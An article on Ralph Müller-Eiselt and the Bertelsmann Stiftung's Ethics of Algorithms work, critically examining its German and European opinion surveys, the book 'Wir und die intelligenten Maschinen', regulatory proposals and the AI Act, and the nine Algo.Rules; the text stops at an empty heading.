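# Ralph Müller-Eiselt on the ethics of algorithms and the Bertelsmann Stiftung's Algo.Rules

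## Müller-Eiselt, the Ethics of Algorithms project and its surveys

Ralph Müller-Eiselt is a German specialist in digital policy and education who worked at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, from 2010 to 2023. There he helped shape the "Ethics of Algorithms" project (*Ethik der Algorithmen*), whose staff studied the effects of software that rates people or makes decisions about them, and argued for public control of such software. With Jörg Dräger, then a member of the foundation's executive board, he wrote the book *Wir und die intelligenten Maschinen* (2019). The project also produced a series of opinion surveys, nine rules for designing and using algorithms called the Algo.Rules and, with partners, a method for rating how well a system respects a given value. Most of this was teamwork. Müller-Eiselt co-wrote the book, but on the surveys he is listed as the person responsible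 for the publication and co-signed the forewords.

Before 2010 he worked for the executive board of Leuphana University Lüneburg and for the science ministry of Lower Saxony, according to Forum Bildung Digitalisierung (2023), the education association that he now heads. He started at the Bertelsmann Stiftung as an assistant to the executive board, later became a senior expert, and from early 2019 directed its programmes on "megatrends" and on digitalisation and the public interest. The association's notice of his appointment gives 1 November 2023 as his first day, but a later biography, reframe[Tech]'s *Ralph Müller-Eiselt*, gives October. He had played a large part in founding the association in 2017.

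Reinhard Mohn, who turned his family's publishing house, Bertelsmann, into an international media group, set up the foundation in 1977 and later transferred most of the company's capital to it. Together with two related foundations, it holds about four fifths of the shares, while a separate management company controls the votes. So the main shareholder of a media and services group was proposing rules for the kind of software that media companies use every day to choose news and place advertising. That is a good reason to look at how the pollsters worded their questions, which is fairly easy because the foundation published the wording of the main questions and, for 2022, the raw data.

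### The project and its terms

An algorithm, in the narrow sense, is a rule that a computer program follows. The project dealt more broadly with *algorithmic systems*, which include the software, its data, its goals, and the people and procedures that use its output. Carla Hustedt, who led the project, explained this scope in *Bertelsmann Stiftung*, a profile by DWIH New York, the German research and innovation centre in that city. She said that error and bias can enter through the data, the code, the goals or the way people interpret the result. *Algorithmic decision-making* (ADM) is the whole process by which such a system prepares or makes a decision about people, including the part played by a bank clerk who reads a credit score and then refuses the loan. The project's standard was the *public interest* (*Gemeinwohl*), the good of society as a whole, and much of its work concerned *participation*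 (*Teilhabe*), people's fair access to education, work, services and public life.

Its staff, four researchers at the time of the profile, wanted to make the public aware of algorithmic processes, give the debate a basis in facts, and develop and test solutions. Konrad Lischka co-wrote four of the first six discussion papers, including a collection of international cases and an overview of possible remedies. By 2022 Julia Gundlach was co-leading the project. The surveys served the first two aims, since informing the public requires some idea of what it already knows.

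### Germany in 2018

The first survey, *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* ("What Germany knows and thinks about algorithms"; Fischer and Petersen 2018), appeared in May 2018. Sarah Fischer belonged to the project, and Thomas Petersen works at the Institut für Demoskopie Allensbach, the polling institute that included their twelve questions in a multi-topic poll. Its interviewers questioned 1,221 people aged 16 and over, face to face, between 5 and 18 January 2018. They chose respondents by quota, each finding set numbers of men and women, age groups and occupations in line with official statistics. Fischer and Petersen give a margin of error of about three percentage points, though strictly such a margin applies only to random samples. They asked about "algorithms" rather than "artificial intelligence" because they did not want people to imagine software as clever as a human.

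Interviewers first asked an open question about what came to mind at the word "algorithm". Forty-five percent had no clear answer. Thirty-eight percent tried a definition, but only 12 percent of all respondents got it broadly right, and others just said "mathematics" or "computer". Interviewers then explained the term, and 72 percent remembered having heard it before. By their own estimate, 10 percent knew *recht genau* (fairly exactly) how algorithms work, 31 percent had a rough idea and 56 percent knew hardly anything. The study's English summary renders *recht genau* as "exactly", which is too strong.

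Respondents also received 16 cards, each describing one use of algorithms, and picked out the ones they already knew about. Fifty-five percent knew of personalised advertising and 48 percent of credit scoring. Fewer knew of uses where a decision can change a person's life. Thirty-five percent knew of software that pre-selects job applicants, 28 percent of software used in diagnosing illness, and 18 percent of programs that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime.

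When asked whether decisions based on algorithms bring more opportunities or more risks, 18 percent of respondents chose opportunities, 36 percent chose risks, and 46 percent were undecided. Fischer and Petersen point out that the undecided share in German polls is usually around 10 percent and rarely reaches 20.

People had much firmer views on decisions about themselves. Seventy-nine percent preferred to be judged by a human, and 6 percent by an algorithm. Managing warehouse space was the only task that a clear majority, 57 percent, would leave to a computer alone. Forty-nine percent did not want a computer even to make suggestions in the pre-selection of job applicants, and 54 percent did not want it to do so in assessing the risk of reoffending. Sixty-three percent wanted stricter controls, and 7 percent saw no need for them. Clear majorities backed a right to a second opinion, a right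 to information, an ethics committee and an "algorithm TÜV", an inspection body modelled on the agencies that test German cars. Seventy-three percent favoured a ban on decisions that algorithms make alone, and 10 percent favoured a ban on all algorithms.

Dräger and Müller-Eiselt summed this up in their joint foreword as *Unkenntnis, Unentschlossenheit und Unbehagen* (ignorance, indecision and unease). The same three words head the study's main chapters, so the phrase is at least as much Fischer and Petersen's. In response, Dräger and Müller-Eiselt called for more knowledge at every level, a sober debate, and transparency and effective control so that people could come to trust these systems. They hoped that informed weighing and acceptance would replace uninformed scepticism.

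The survey gives more support to the "weighing" than to the "acceptance". Respondents with at least a rough idea of how algorithms work agreed more often with positive statements about them, 42 percent on average against 31 percent in the whole sample. But they also agreed more often with negative statements, 53 percent against 47. They were less likely to reject computer involvement outright, and no less keen on controls. A regression analysis, which separates the influence of one factor from that of the others, also showed that people's general attitude to technical progress mattered more than their knowledge of algorithms. Fischer and Petersen concede that education could only partly offset a general distrust of technology.

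### What an answer about a ban is worth

The finding that 73 percent of respondents would ban some uses of algorithms may be hard to interpret, because more than half of the respondents knew hardly anything about algorithms. Fischer and Petersen describe the answers on attitudes as mostly spontaneous reactions, not settled opinions, and an experiment inside the survey shows how easily such reactions change. Half of the sample saw the 16 cards before saying how much algorithms would affect their daily lives in ten years, and the other half answered first. Of those who saw the cards first, 61 percent expected a strong influence, compared with 48 percent of the others.

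Two of the answers are also in tension, since 57 percent would let a computer run a warehouse alone, but 73 percent would ban decisions taken by algorithms alone. If both questions went to the same people, at least 30 percent must have given both answers. They probably took the ban to cover only decisions about people. The 79 percent who preferred human judgement were choosing between only two cartoon figures that interviewers showed them, one who wanted algorithms to judge "instead of" humans and one who felt uneasy about that. Neither figure proposed that a machine advise and a person decide.

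The answers are still meaningful. Respondents had heard a definition of the term before the question about the ban, and they distinguished between two bans, with 73 percent supporting one and 10 percent the other. Their resistance grew with the stakes, from spell-checking up to criminal justice. The best evidence is that respondents who said they had a rough idea of how algorithms work backed nearly all the proposed measures slightly more often than average. If ignorance had been driving the demand for control, that demand should have been weaker among them.

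People can want a person to answer for a decision without knowing how the software reached it, much as a patient can want a doctor's signature on a prescription without knowing pharmacology. The 73 percent deserves to be taken seriously as a statement of that wish, but it is a much weaker guide to legislation. A clerk who approves every recommendation unread has formally made the decision, and lawmakers can't tell from the survey whether the respondents would have wanted that banned as well.

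### Europe in 2019, Germany again in 2022

Grzymek and Puntschuh (2019), in *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms*, asked the questions in the 28 states that then made up the European Union. The firm Dalia Research collected the data through eupinions, the foundation's platform for European opinion research. The results were representative of the Union as a whole and of each of its six most populous members. Forty-eight percent of Europeans did not know what an algorithm is. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *What Europe knows about Algorithms* (2019), the press release on the survey, a fifth had no idea where algorithms are used, and 64 percent felt uncomfortable with computers making decisions about them without human involvement. Seventy-four percent wanted more rigorous controls.

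Respondents seemed much more positive than in the German poll of 2018. Forty-six percent saw more benefits than problems and 20 percent saw more problems than benefits, almost the reverse of the German result. Some of the difference may be real, since Germans were also rather sceptical in the European survey. But "benefits and problems" is milder wording than "opportunities and risks", and a different firm did the polling, so subtracting one set of figures from the other would be a mistake.

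The comparison between countries is more useful because the questions were the same. In Poland, whose population was comparatively well informed, 56 percent saw more benefits, the only absolute majority among the six large countries. Three percent of Poles called algorithms "scary", compared with 21 percent of the French. The British were also fairly positive, but 28 percent of them could not pick a single use of algorithms from a list on which every item was correct, so approval can be just as uninformed as rejection. In their preface, Dräger and Müller-Eiselt called the results "sobering" and asked for effective control mechanisms to be placed high on the political agenda, with European action wherever feasible.

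Allensbach surveyed the German public again in 2020 and 2022. *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz weiß und denkt* (Overdiek and Petersen 2022) reports the later survey, which used nine questions and the same method. Interviewers spoke to 1,090 people between 6 and 20 January 2022. For several questions they split the sample, asking 523 people about "algorithms" and 567 about "artificial intelligence". The margin of error for groups of that size is closer to four percentage points than three. The results for questions that match those of 2018 compare as follows.

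| Share of respondents in Germany | January 2018 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard the term "algorithm" | 72% | 81% |
| Say they know at least roughly how algorithms work | 41% | 60% |
| See more opportunities | 18% | 21% |
| See more risks | 36% | 36% |
| Undecided between the two | 46% | 43% |
| See a strong influence on their own daily life | 27% | 29% |
| Would let a computer alone select the news they see online | 33% | 45% |
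| Would let a computer alone recognise faces in public video surveillance | 36% | 51% |

People felt better informed and were more willing to leave decisions to machines, but their overall view of whether this is good or bad had hardly changed. Knowledge also grew unevenly. The share who knew little or nothing about algorithms fell from 31 to 17 percent among people with a university-entrance certificate or a degree, but by only seven percentage points among those with the lowest school certificate.

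Acceptance usually falls as the possible social harm grows, but acceptance of face recognition rose by 15 points even though the technology can do a great deal of harm. Overdiek and Petersen warn of an "unknowing acceptance", nearly the opposite of the foundation's fear in 2018 that people would reject what they did not understand. In the new foreword they signed, Gundlach and Müller-Eiselt again call for broader knowledge, more nuanced reporting and effective control, so that society can use the technology for the public interest.

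In this study, 63 percent of respondents said they had never noticed a disadvantage from an automated decision, either for themselves or for someone they know. The text gives this share as 80 percent, which wrongly includes the 17 percent who were undecided. Ten percent had felt disadvantaged themselves, and 11 percent knew somebody who had. Overdiek and Petersen add, without offering data, that nearly everyone has been at a disadvantage at some point, if only through a higher online price based on their search history.

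The split sample is also relevant to the choice of words in 2018. Respondents associated "artificial intelligence" with progress (73 percent) and a loss of control (53 percent) more often than they did "algorithm" (54 and 38 percent). Yet only 14 percent thought that AI had a strong influence on their lives, half as many as for algorithms. The survey took place ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people would have talked to such a system.

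### AI in schools since 2023

Bitkom's *Schule und KI* (2026), a survey release from the German digital industry's association, reports that 58 percent of German teachers use AI for school purposes and 66 percent see it as an opportunity for education. These figures don't describe the general public, and Bitkom's members have an interest in good news about technology. But the release also reports that schools are split into two camps by their equipment and their staff's digital skills, and that four out of five teachers consider political support for digital education insufficient.

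Unequal access of this sort has been Müller-Eiselt's main subject since he changed jobs. He and his team signed the foreword to the *Jahresbericht 2024*, the annual report of the association Forum Bildung Digitalisierung. They start from ICILS 2023, an international study of pupils' computer and information skills. Those skills had declined in Germany, and the digital divide between pupils with good access and skills and pupils without remained large. Their standard is again *Teilhabe*, meaning that schools should enable every child to take an active part in a digital society. They argue that schools should adopt AI systematically, as "part of the solution", while dealing with disinformation, hate speech and the digital divide.

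In an interview in the same report, he said the debate had moved from whether schools should go digital to how. He said the potential and challenges of AI matter to him, as does a stronger voice for pupils and for European makers of educational technology. He described the association's two main levers as training school leaders and improving cooperation between the bodies that run and supervise schools.

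He has been less specific about what AI should do for disadvantaged pupils. At a Berlin conference in November 2025, covered in Forum Bildung Digitalisierung's *Dimension Digitalisierung*, the education researcher Sebastian Becker-Genschow argued that AI could help close the digital divide if every child had free access to the best language models and learned to use them responsibly. Müller-Eiselt told the same audience, "We urgently need to overcome the digital divide." The tasks he then listed were training at all levels of the education system, the balance between individual and shared learning, and cooperative administration.

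## The case for public oversight in "Wir und die intelligenten Maschinen"

The 2018 survey found broad support for stricter control of algorithms but gave lawmakers little guidance on what to control or who should do it. In *Wir und die intelligenten Maschinen*, Dräger and Müller-Eiselt (2019) took up both questions, using more than 40 cases from medicine, policing, schools and other fields. Four colleagues, including Carla Hustedt and Sarah Fischer, worked on the book with them. An English edition, *We Humans and the Intelligent Machines*, followed in March 2020.

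### From human error to politics

The argument starts with human weakness. People cope badly with too much information, decide similar cases differently and discriminate without noticing. Software can correct some of these faults because it can apply the same criteria to everyone. *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* (Krüger and Lischka 2018), a working paper with a foreword that Müller-Eiselt co-signed, gives the example of a job applicant with a foreign-sounding name. Recruiters tend to hold such a name against an applicant, but a program can leave it out of the assessment.

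The same software can also make matters worse. In a lecture in February 2020, *Wir und die Algorithmen*, Müller-Eiselt paired each benefit with a failure. Automated speech tests can help officials check where a migrant comes from, but even a native speaker may fail them. In recruitment, he said, golfers hire golfers and sailors hire sailors. Software could draw up the shortlist without prejudice, but it could also shut some applicants out of the labour market altogether. A prejudiced program harms more people than a prejudiced manager at one firm, because it screens applicants at every firm that uses it. His earlier talk, *When Machines Judge People* (2017), adds that some errors go unnoticed because an applicant whom the software rejects never gets the chance to prove it wrong.

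Describing recruitment software as "without prejudice" was too generous. *Algorithmenkontrolle* (2019), a position paper by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, notes that the program Amazon built to assess applications put women at a disadvantage. A program that learns from past hiring decisions also learns the preferences of the people who made them, and then applies those preferences to every application.

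Whether software corrects or amplifies human error therefore depends on people, above all on the goals they set for it. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt use an example about satnavs to show why setting these goals is political. Suppose a motorway is closed, and traffic will keep moving only if some drivers take a short diversion and others take a long one. An environmentally minded programmer might send economical cars the long way to save fuel. If that way is ten kilometres longer, a car that burns five litres per hundred kilometres uses an extra half litre, while one that burns twelve would use an extra 1.2 litres. But this rule also gets the owners of big luxury cars home first. A lottery would be fairer but would use more fuel. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt conclude that no answer is plainly right, and that the public should debate the choice instead of leaving it to carmakers or programmers.

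The example shows that a technically perfect program can still contain a value judgement, but not that the public should make that judgement. Newspapers and restaurants make such judgements without consulting the public. The diversion is a public matter because it affects people who never chose the software. Residents already campaign to close streets to through traffic so that route planners will stop sending cars past their homes. The argument for public oversight is strongest where people can't avoid a system or where it harms third parties, and much weaker for, say, a program that recommends films.

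Dräger and Müller-Eiselt also wanted a different name for the technology. According to a summary of the book by reframe[Tech], a later project of the foundation, "artificial intelligence" suggests a replacement, like an artificial hip. They preferred "augmented intelligence", meaning machines that work only on human instructions and extend human abilities at particular points. On this view, a doctor working with diagnostic software makes fewer errors than either would alone. The term describes a hope about how people will use the software, but vzbv thought that most bank clerks, for instance, had no real power to overrule a credit score.

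### What the New York cases prove

The book opens in New York, where city agencies were using algorithms to assign school places, plan police patrols and look for welfare fraud. Its best success story is school admissions. Every year some 80,000 pupils apply to high schools, choosing from more than 400 options. Until 2003 officials assigned the places by hand, and 41 percent of pupils got none of the schools on their list. With an algorithm designed by the economist Alvin Roth, that share fell to 4 percent.

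In this method, each pupil first applies to the school at the top of their list. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps the ones it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Each school then compares its new applicants with the pupils it has kept, and may drop some of those pupils. The places become final only when no rejected pupil has a school left to try. This prevents some pupils from holding several offers while others have none, as used to happen.

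But the wish list also grew from four schools to twelve, which by itself makes it easier to get a school on the list. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt acknowledge this but say it doesn't explain the whole improvement. Their other figures support them. Half of the pupils got their first choice and another third their second, so only about 17 percent missed both, whereas 41 percent had once missed all four. The case shows that a better rule can distribute the same places better. As Dräger and Müller-Eiselt say, it doesn't create more good schools. Pupils with poor marks or from poor homes still tend to end up in underfunded ones, while richer families pay advisers to help with the list. Müller-Eiselt contrasted New York with France, where the system for allocating places partly used postcodes, and so indirectly social status, and kept its criteria secret.

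Dräger and Müller-Eiselt next cite a study's calculation that New York City could detain 42 percent fewer people awaiting trial, without more crime, if it released those who posed a low risk. The figure comes from a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a model on records of past arrests and compared its choices with those of the judges. Because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, they compared strict judges with lenient ones who had handled similar cases. The main outcome they measured was whether defendants failed to appear in court, which is narrower than "crime".

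So the 42 percent is good evidence that judges jail many of the wrong people, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a real court, where judges may ignore the software. According to Dräger and Müller-Eiselt, in a Virginia test that was closer to practice, courts that used algorithms ordered detention half as often as courts that did not, without more defendants missing their trial or committing another offence. They also report that New York's strictest judge demanded bail more than twice as often as the most lenient. Software could narrow that gap if both judges followed it.

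The book uses the case of Eric Loomis to show how an algorithm may harm an individual. In 2013 a Wisconsin court sentenced him to six years in prison for an offence that, the book says, usually brings only probation. The judge had seen a high risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that draws on the answers to 137 questions and whose maker refused to publish the formula. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt write that the score contributed to the long sentence. How much it contributed is doubtful, because the judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence and allowed courts to keep using such scores, provided that they came with written warnings about their limits and were not the deciding factor. Because Loomis could not examine how the program had weighed the facts about him, the case is much better evidence of a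 problem with defence rights than of an algorithm sending a man to prison.

Two other cases are weaker than they look. Murders in New York fell by 80 percent in 20 years, but Dräger and Müller-Eiselt admit that nobody can say how much of this is due to software that predicts where crimes will happen. They also note the danger of a loop, in which police find most crime where they search most and then return there because of the data. On welfare fraud, the city recovered 29 million dollars from 48,000 investigations in 2009 and 46.5 million from 30,000 in 2014, after it had introduced an algorithm. The amount recovered per investigation rose from about 600 dollars to 1,550. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt infer that the number of false suspicions fell too. It may have, but the amount recovered does not show how many innocent people were investigated.

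The chapter's hero is James Vacca, a city councillor from the Bronx. In August 2017 he proposed that agencies should have to publish the source code of their algorithms. Experts objected that this would endanger security, help fraudsters and expose trade secrets. On 11 December the council passed a weaker law, which set up a commission to work out rules on disclosure by the end of 2019. The book calls this an important victory and the move towards openness seemingly unstoppable. A slide by Müller-Eiselt, dated the day before the vote, already credits New Yorkers with having "successfully demanded" a transparency law.

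The commission disappointed many of its supporters. It reported in November 2019 without a full list of the systems in use, and some members complained that the city would not give them the information they needed. The mayor created a post for an algorithms officer. A further law requiring agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use came only in 2022. Vacca's law shows that politicians can put the subject on the agenda, but also that a body without the power to demand documents can achieve little.

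### The four proposals

Dräger and Müller-Eiselt call for effective control, diversity, competence at all levels, and public debate about where a society uses algorithms, for what purpose and under which rules. The lecture suggests public consultations and a "package leaflet" like the one that comes with medicine. Müller-Eiselt argues that programmers should not set some goals alone, for example the goal of software that assigns patients to hospital beds. The software could optimize for full wards, the highest bills to insurers, the best care or the hospital's reputation, and each goal would put different patients in the beds.

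Diversity means that several systems with different goals and operators should exist side by side. Krüger and Lischka argue that people can turn elsewhere if one system misjudges them, and that comparing systems exposes mistakes. If five employers use the same program, and it wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in five, then one in five suitable applicants is rejected by all five employers. With five different programs that have the same error rate but make independent errors, only about three in 10,000 are. Real programs often learn from similar data and make similar mistakes, so buying from different suppliers helps less than this example suggests.

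Access to data is therefore central to the proposal. Krüger and Lischka describe ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. In the annual contest based on it, the best program's accuracy rose from 71.8 percent in 2010 to 97.3 percent in 2017. But they note that Facebook and Google could train face recognition on millions of their users' pictures, which cannot be published for data protection reasons. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt want better access to data so that new competitors can enter the market. The lecture adds rules for public purchasing and money for projects in the public interest.

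Citizens, the people who build and buy software, and the state are all meant to gain algorithmic competence. A state agency for algorithmic competence would help the whole public administration build knowledge quickly. In the book's summary, the agency's job is to teach and advise, which is more modest than some earlier ideas. Krüger and Lischka had discussed a central agency that would watch technical developments, classify systems and identify those in need of supervision. They cite the American lawyer Andrew Tutt, who wanted a central authority to approve dangerous algorithms before they reach the market.

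"Wir und die intelligenten Maschinen" argues that people should be able to recognise, check and contest algorithmic decisions. It rejects both a standard inspection for every algorithm and a separate algorithm law. It recommends that lawmakers mainly supplement existing laws and strengthen established regulators, such as those for finance and medicines.

Müller-Eiselt explained in the lecture that authorities could examine a system before, during or after its use, depending on its reach, the structure of its market, its relevance to participation and the harm it could do. His models were drug approval and building permits for checks in advance, food inspection for checks during use, and the federal office that investigates air accidents for checks afterwards. The scheme builds on one by Krüger and Lischka, who had complained that proposals for supervision were still vague and wanted someone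 to find out first which regulators already covered which uses.

Each model fits a different kind of error. A test before use can catch skewed data but reveals little about a program that later changes through updates or further learning, so repeated inspections suit such programs better. An investigation after the event can find out why one person was refused a loan if the operator has kept records like those of a flight recorder. The lecture gives no method for weighing the four criteria against each other. A voice assistant that steers shoppers to slightly more expensive sellers has enormous reach but does little harm to each shopper, and vzbv placed it in the middle of its own scale for a similar reason. The AI Ethics Impact Group took up this problem with its risk classes later in 2020.

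### A separate law or stronger regulators?

The closest German comparison is vzbv's May 2019 paper. vzbv also preferred existing regulators. Sector authorities know their field, and vzbv reported a growing view that one authority for all algorithms would be unsuitable. But it wanted far more binding law than "supplementing" suggests. It called for a legal test for identifying risky systems, approval before sale in sensitive fields such as health and automated driving, and technical interfaces through which officials could inspect a system at any time. Operators of relevant systems would be liable for damage even without fault. A support unit would supply technical expertise to authorities that lacked it.

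The legal reasoning came largely from an expert opinion that vzbv had commissioned, so the two are not independent. Martini (2019), in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, saw some appeal in a single authority, which could gather scarce technical knowledge in one place, but rejected it for two reasons. It would still need specialists in competition, data protection and discrimination law. And Germany's constitution leaves the enforcement of federal laws mostly to the states, while EU law protects the independence of data protection authorities. He instead proposed a federal support unit modelled on the national metrology institute and the federal office for information security. He was more cautious than vzbv on liability, and wanted liability without fault only in especially sensitive uses such as care robots. He also suggested that operators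 who kept inadequate records should have to prove in court that their system had acted lawfully.

For Dräger and Müller-Eiselt, oversight is a harder problem in fields where no regulator is responsible. Banks have a financial supervisor, but recruitment software has no comparable one, so strengthening existing regulators does little for job applicants. Krüger and Lischka noted that Germany's anti-discrimination office could not even bring a case of its own.

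Existing law turned out to reach further than vzbv feared. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. vzbv wanted to add "predominantly", because a bank clerk's signature might otherwise be enough to escape the rule. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the European Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The ruling is a point in favour of working with existing laws, though it came more than five years after the regulation took effect.

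The European Union nevertheless chose a separate law, the AI Act of 2024, which applies across sectors and covers several of the book's subjects, including recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring and parts of policing and criminal justice. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. In most of these fields, providers check their own systems, so the procedure is much weaker than drug approval, where a public authority examines the evidence before anyone may sell the product.

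Supervision looks more like what the book proposed. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities. Under the bill that the federal cabinet approved in February 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates energy and telecommunications networks, becomes the main supervisor. The financial supervisor BaFin oversees AI in finance, and existing authorities keep the products they already oversee. A coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur is to help the other authorities, much like the support unit that Martini and vzbv had asked for. Martini objected on constitutional grounds to taking tasks away from the states and the data protection authorities, but the bill mostly distributes duties that did not exist in 2019. It also provides a supervisor for recruitment software, which previously had none.

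The duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and moving those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. On that timetable, binding rules for the recruitment software the book describes would arrive eight years after its publication. A separate law has given Europe wider coverage than the book's approach probably would have, but amending a few sector laws might have been quicker.

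### Superintelligence and the transfer of learning

Dräger and Müller-Eiselt defined superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human. They called it science fiction "until further notice" and said nobody could seriously predict whether it would ever exist. For the time being, they saw less danger in machines that were too powerful than in machines that were not good enough, such as translation programs that produce nonsense or self-driving cars that cause accidents a human might have avoided. They wanted people to focus on the systems that already existed.

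They based this on the claim that AI could not apply what it had learned to a new setting. They wrote that a chess computer like Deep Blue would fail on a nine-by-nine board, and that such programs could not tell a cat from a mouse. Leading experts expected that only humans would be capable of this kind of transfer for the foreseeable future.

Deep Blue was an odd choice even then, because IBM's engineers had programmed most of its chess knowledge by hand in the 1990s. By the end of 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero had used a single learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and nothing carried over between them, so the claim about transfer was still reasonable in 2019.

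It is wrong in 2026. A single general-purpose model now writes software, translates, interprets photographs and proves theorems, and it can take on an unfamiliar task from a written description or a few examples. It can easily tell a cat from a mouse. Such models still make mistakes, so the warning about inadequate machines remains useful, but it no longer covers the whole danger. A capable system with a badly chosen goal can do more damage than a less capable one because it pursues the goal more effectively.

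The case for public oversight still holds, since it depends on people setting the goals, not on machines being limited to narrow tasks. The idea of "augmented intelligence" holds up less well. It assumes that people hand over limited tasks and keep the rest, but AI agents now plan and carry out long chains of steps with little supervision. The 2020 control scheme also needs an addition, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it for. An authority that approves a medicine tests it for a stated illness, but the same model may draft letters and sort job applications. The AI Act deals with this by also placing duties on the developers of such models, whatever their customers do with them. Those duties have applied since August 2025.

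## The nine Algo.Rules and how they were meant to work

In March 2019 the Bertelsmann Stiftung and iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank, published the Algo.Rules, nine rules for people who commission, build or use algorithmic systems. The rules concern what these people can do themselves, whether or not a law requires it, while the book of the same year dealt mainly with what the state should do. In his February 2020 lecture, Müller-Eiselt presented the rules as an example of professional ethics "(not only) for programmers". They carry no authors' names, and the two organisations call them a joint effort of everyone who took part.

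### Three earlier catalogues

Several groups, most of them American, had already drawn up principles of this kind. Noëlle Rohde (2018) compared three sets of these principles for the foundation in *Gütekriterien für algorithmische Prozesse* ("Quality criteria for algorithmic processes"). In his foreword, Müller-Eiselt complained that such catalogues existed in isolation from each other and that new groups started work without learning from earlier ones. He also thought it hard to hold one profession responsible, since clients, programmers and data scientists all shape the result. He preferred to start from the algorithmic process, which connects them.

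The first catalogue came from FAT/ML, a conference series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. It contains five principles and a questionnaire, the "social impact statement", which developers should complete during design, before launch and after launch. Rohde praised these concrete steps. But the document addresses only developers and product designers, and fairness is its only moral criterion. Rohde pointed out that fairness only compares how people are treated, so a decision can be fair and still wrong everyone it affects.

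The US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, had published seven principles in 2017. They cover the whole process, from awareness of possible bias to testing, and address owners, users and politicians as well as programmers. Rohde found them abstract and noted that each relied on the word "should". The third catalogue, the Asilomar AI Principles, came out of a 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute. It has 23 points, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants. It goes furthest on values such as dignity and freedom, but seldom makes clear who should act. Rohde is inconsistent on this last point, because her conclusion praises the Asilomar principles for addressing a wide range of people.

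None of the three showed how its whole catalogue could become a binding standard. They largely left out the role of politics, and none discussed banning systems that failed to meet its criteria. Rohde wanted a German catalogue to fill these gaps and to include moral criteria, including human rights, alongside technical ones.

### Drafting and date

A second preparatory study, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Ethics for Algorithmists*, examined professional codes such as the Hippocratic Oath and the German press code. According to the Algo.Rules website, *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, the study found that codes succeed more often when many people help write them. The two organisations therefore held a first workshop in May 2018, consulted 40 experts over the summer and discussed implementation at another workshop in the autumn. At the end of the year they invited the public to comment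 online.

At the launch they counted 400 participants, and the figure on the website was later "almost 500". These totals combine experts with people who answered the online survey, so they don't show how much any one participant influenced the text. Most of the drafters worked in Germany.

The Algo.Rules were published on 7 March 2019. The German original, *Regeln für die Gestaltung algorithmischer Systeme*, and the publication page both give this date, and the website mentions a press conference that month. Later Bertelsmann Stiftung texts give other dates: an article says April 2019, and the guide for public administration says 2018. The 2018 date may come from the drafting period, or from Müller-Eiselt's foreword to Rohde's study, in which he announced that the rules would be published that autumn.

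### What the rules demand

The nine rules, with their official English names, are:

1. Strengthen competency. Everyone who develops or operates a system, or decides on its use, must understand how it works and what effects it may have, as far as their role requires.
2. Define responsibilities. A person or organisation must answer for the system's effects and may not shift this duty to the software, its users or the people it affects.
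3. Document goals and anticipated impact. Before using a system, an organisation must define its goals, record the data and models, and assess the likely consequences, including discrimination and harm to the public interest.
4. Guarantee security. Developers must test the system in a protected environment before use, and those in charge must guard it and its data against attack and manipulation.
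5. Provide labeling. People must be able to recognise that a decision or prediction comes from an algorithm, especially when the system imitates a human.
6. Ensure intelligibility. The organisation must publish plain information about the data, models, structure and possible effects, and check whether a simpler system would do nearly as well.
7. Safeguard manageability. People must keep control of the system and be able to change it for as long as they use it. If they cannot guarantee this, they should not use it.
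8. Monitor impact. The organisation must check regularly that the system serves its goals and complies with the law, and must correct it if it does harm. Outside bodies should be able to audit it without exposing legitimate business secrets.
9. Establish complaint mechanisms. People affected by a decision, and organisations acting for them, must have an easy way to demand an explanation and to complain.

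The word "must" replaces the ACM's "should", although there is no penalty for breaking a rule. Rule 7 is also the closest the drafters came to the bans Rohde had asked for, but it covers only loss of control. She had wanted to ban systems that threaten human rights or a society's moral values, and an operator can have full control of such a system.

The rules are meant for researchers, data collectors, managers, programmers, testers, interface designers and people who use the output in their daily work. They apply only to systems with a significant effect on people's lives or on society, and the greater the effect, the more strictly an organisation should follow them. In the project's launch post, reframe[Tech] names car navigation and spell-checking as software that needs less control. This fits a little awkwardly with Müller-Eiselt's book with Dräger, which uses a satnav to show that a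 programmer's choice of goal can be political.

The two organisations describe the rules as formal criteria without moral norms, and hoped this would make them usable in different cultures. This approach went against Rohde's advice. The description is not quite accurate. A duty to explain decisions and hear complaints rests on the moral view that people are owed reasons, and rule 3 explicitly mentions discrimination and the public interest. But the rules don't rank goals, so organisations with opposite aims can both follow them.

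Organisations were meant to treat the nine rules as a unit and build them in "by design", from the start of development. A complaint from a rejected job applicant shows why. She needs to know that software was involved (rule 5), understand roughly how it reached its result (rule 6) and find someone who is responsible (rule 2). The employer can judge her complaint only by comparing the decision with the goals it recorded (rule 3), and can correct an error only if someone can still change the program (rule 7). If the developers didn't build in a log, reconstructing the decision months later may be impossible.

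### A hospital bed

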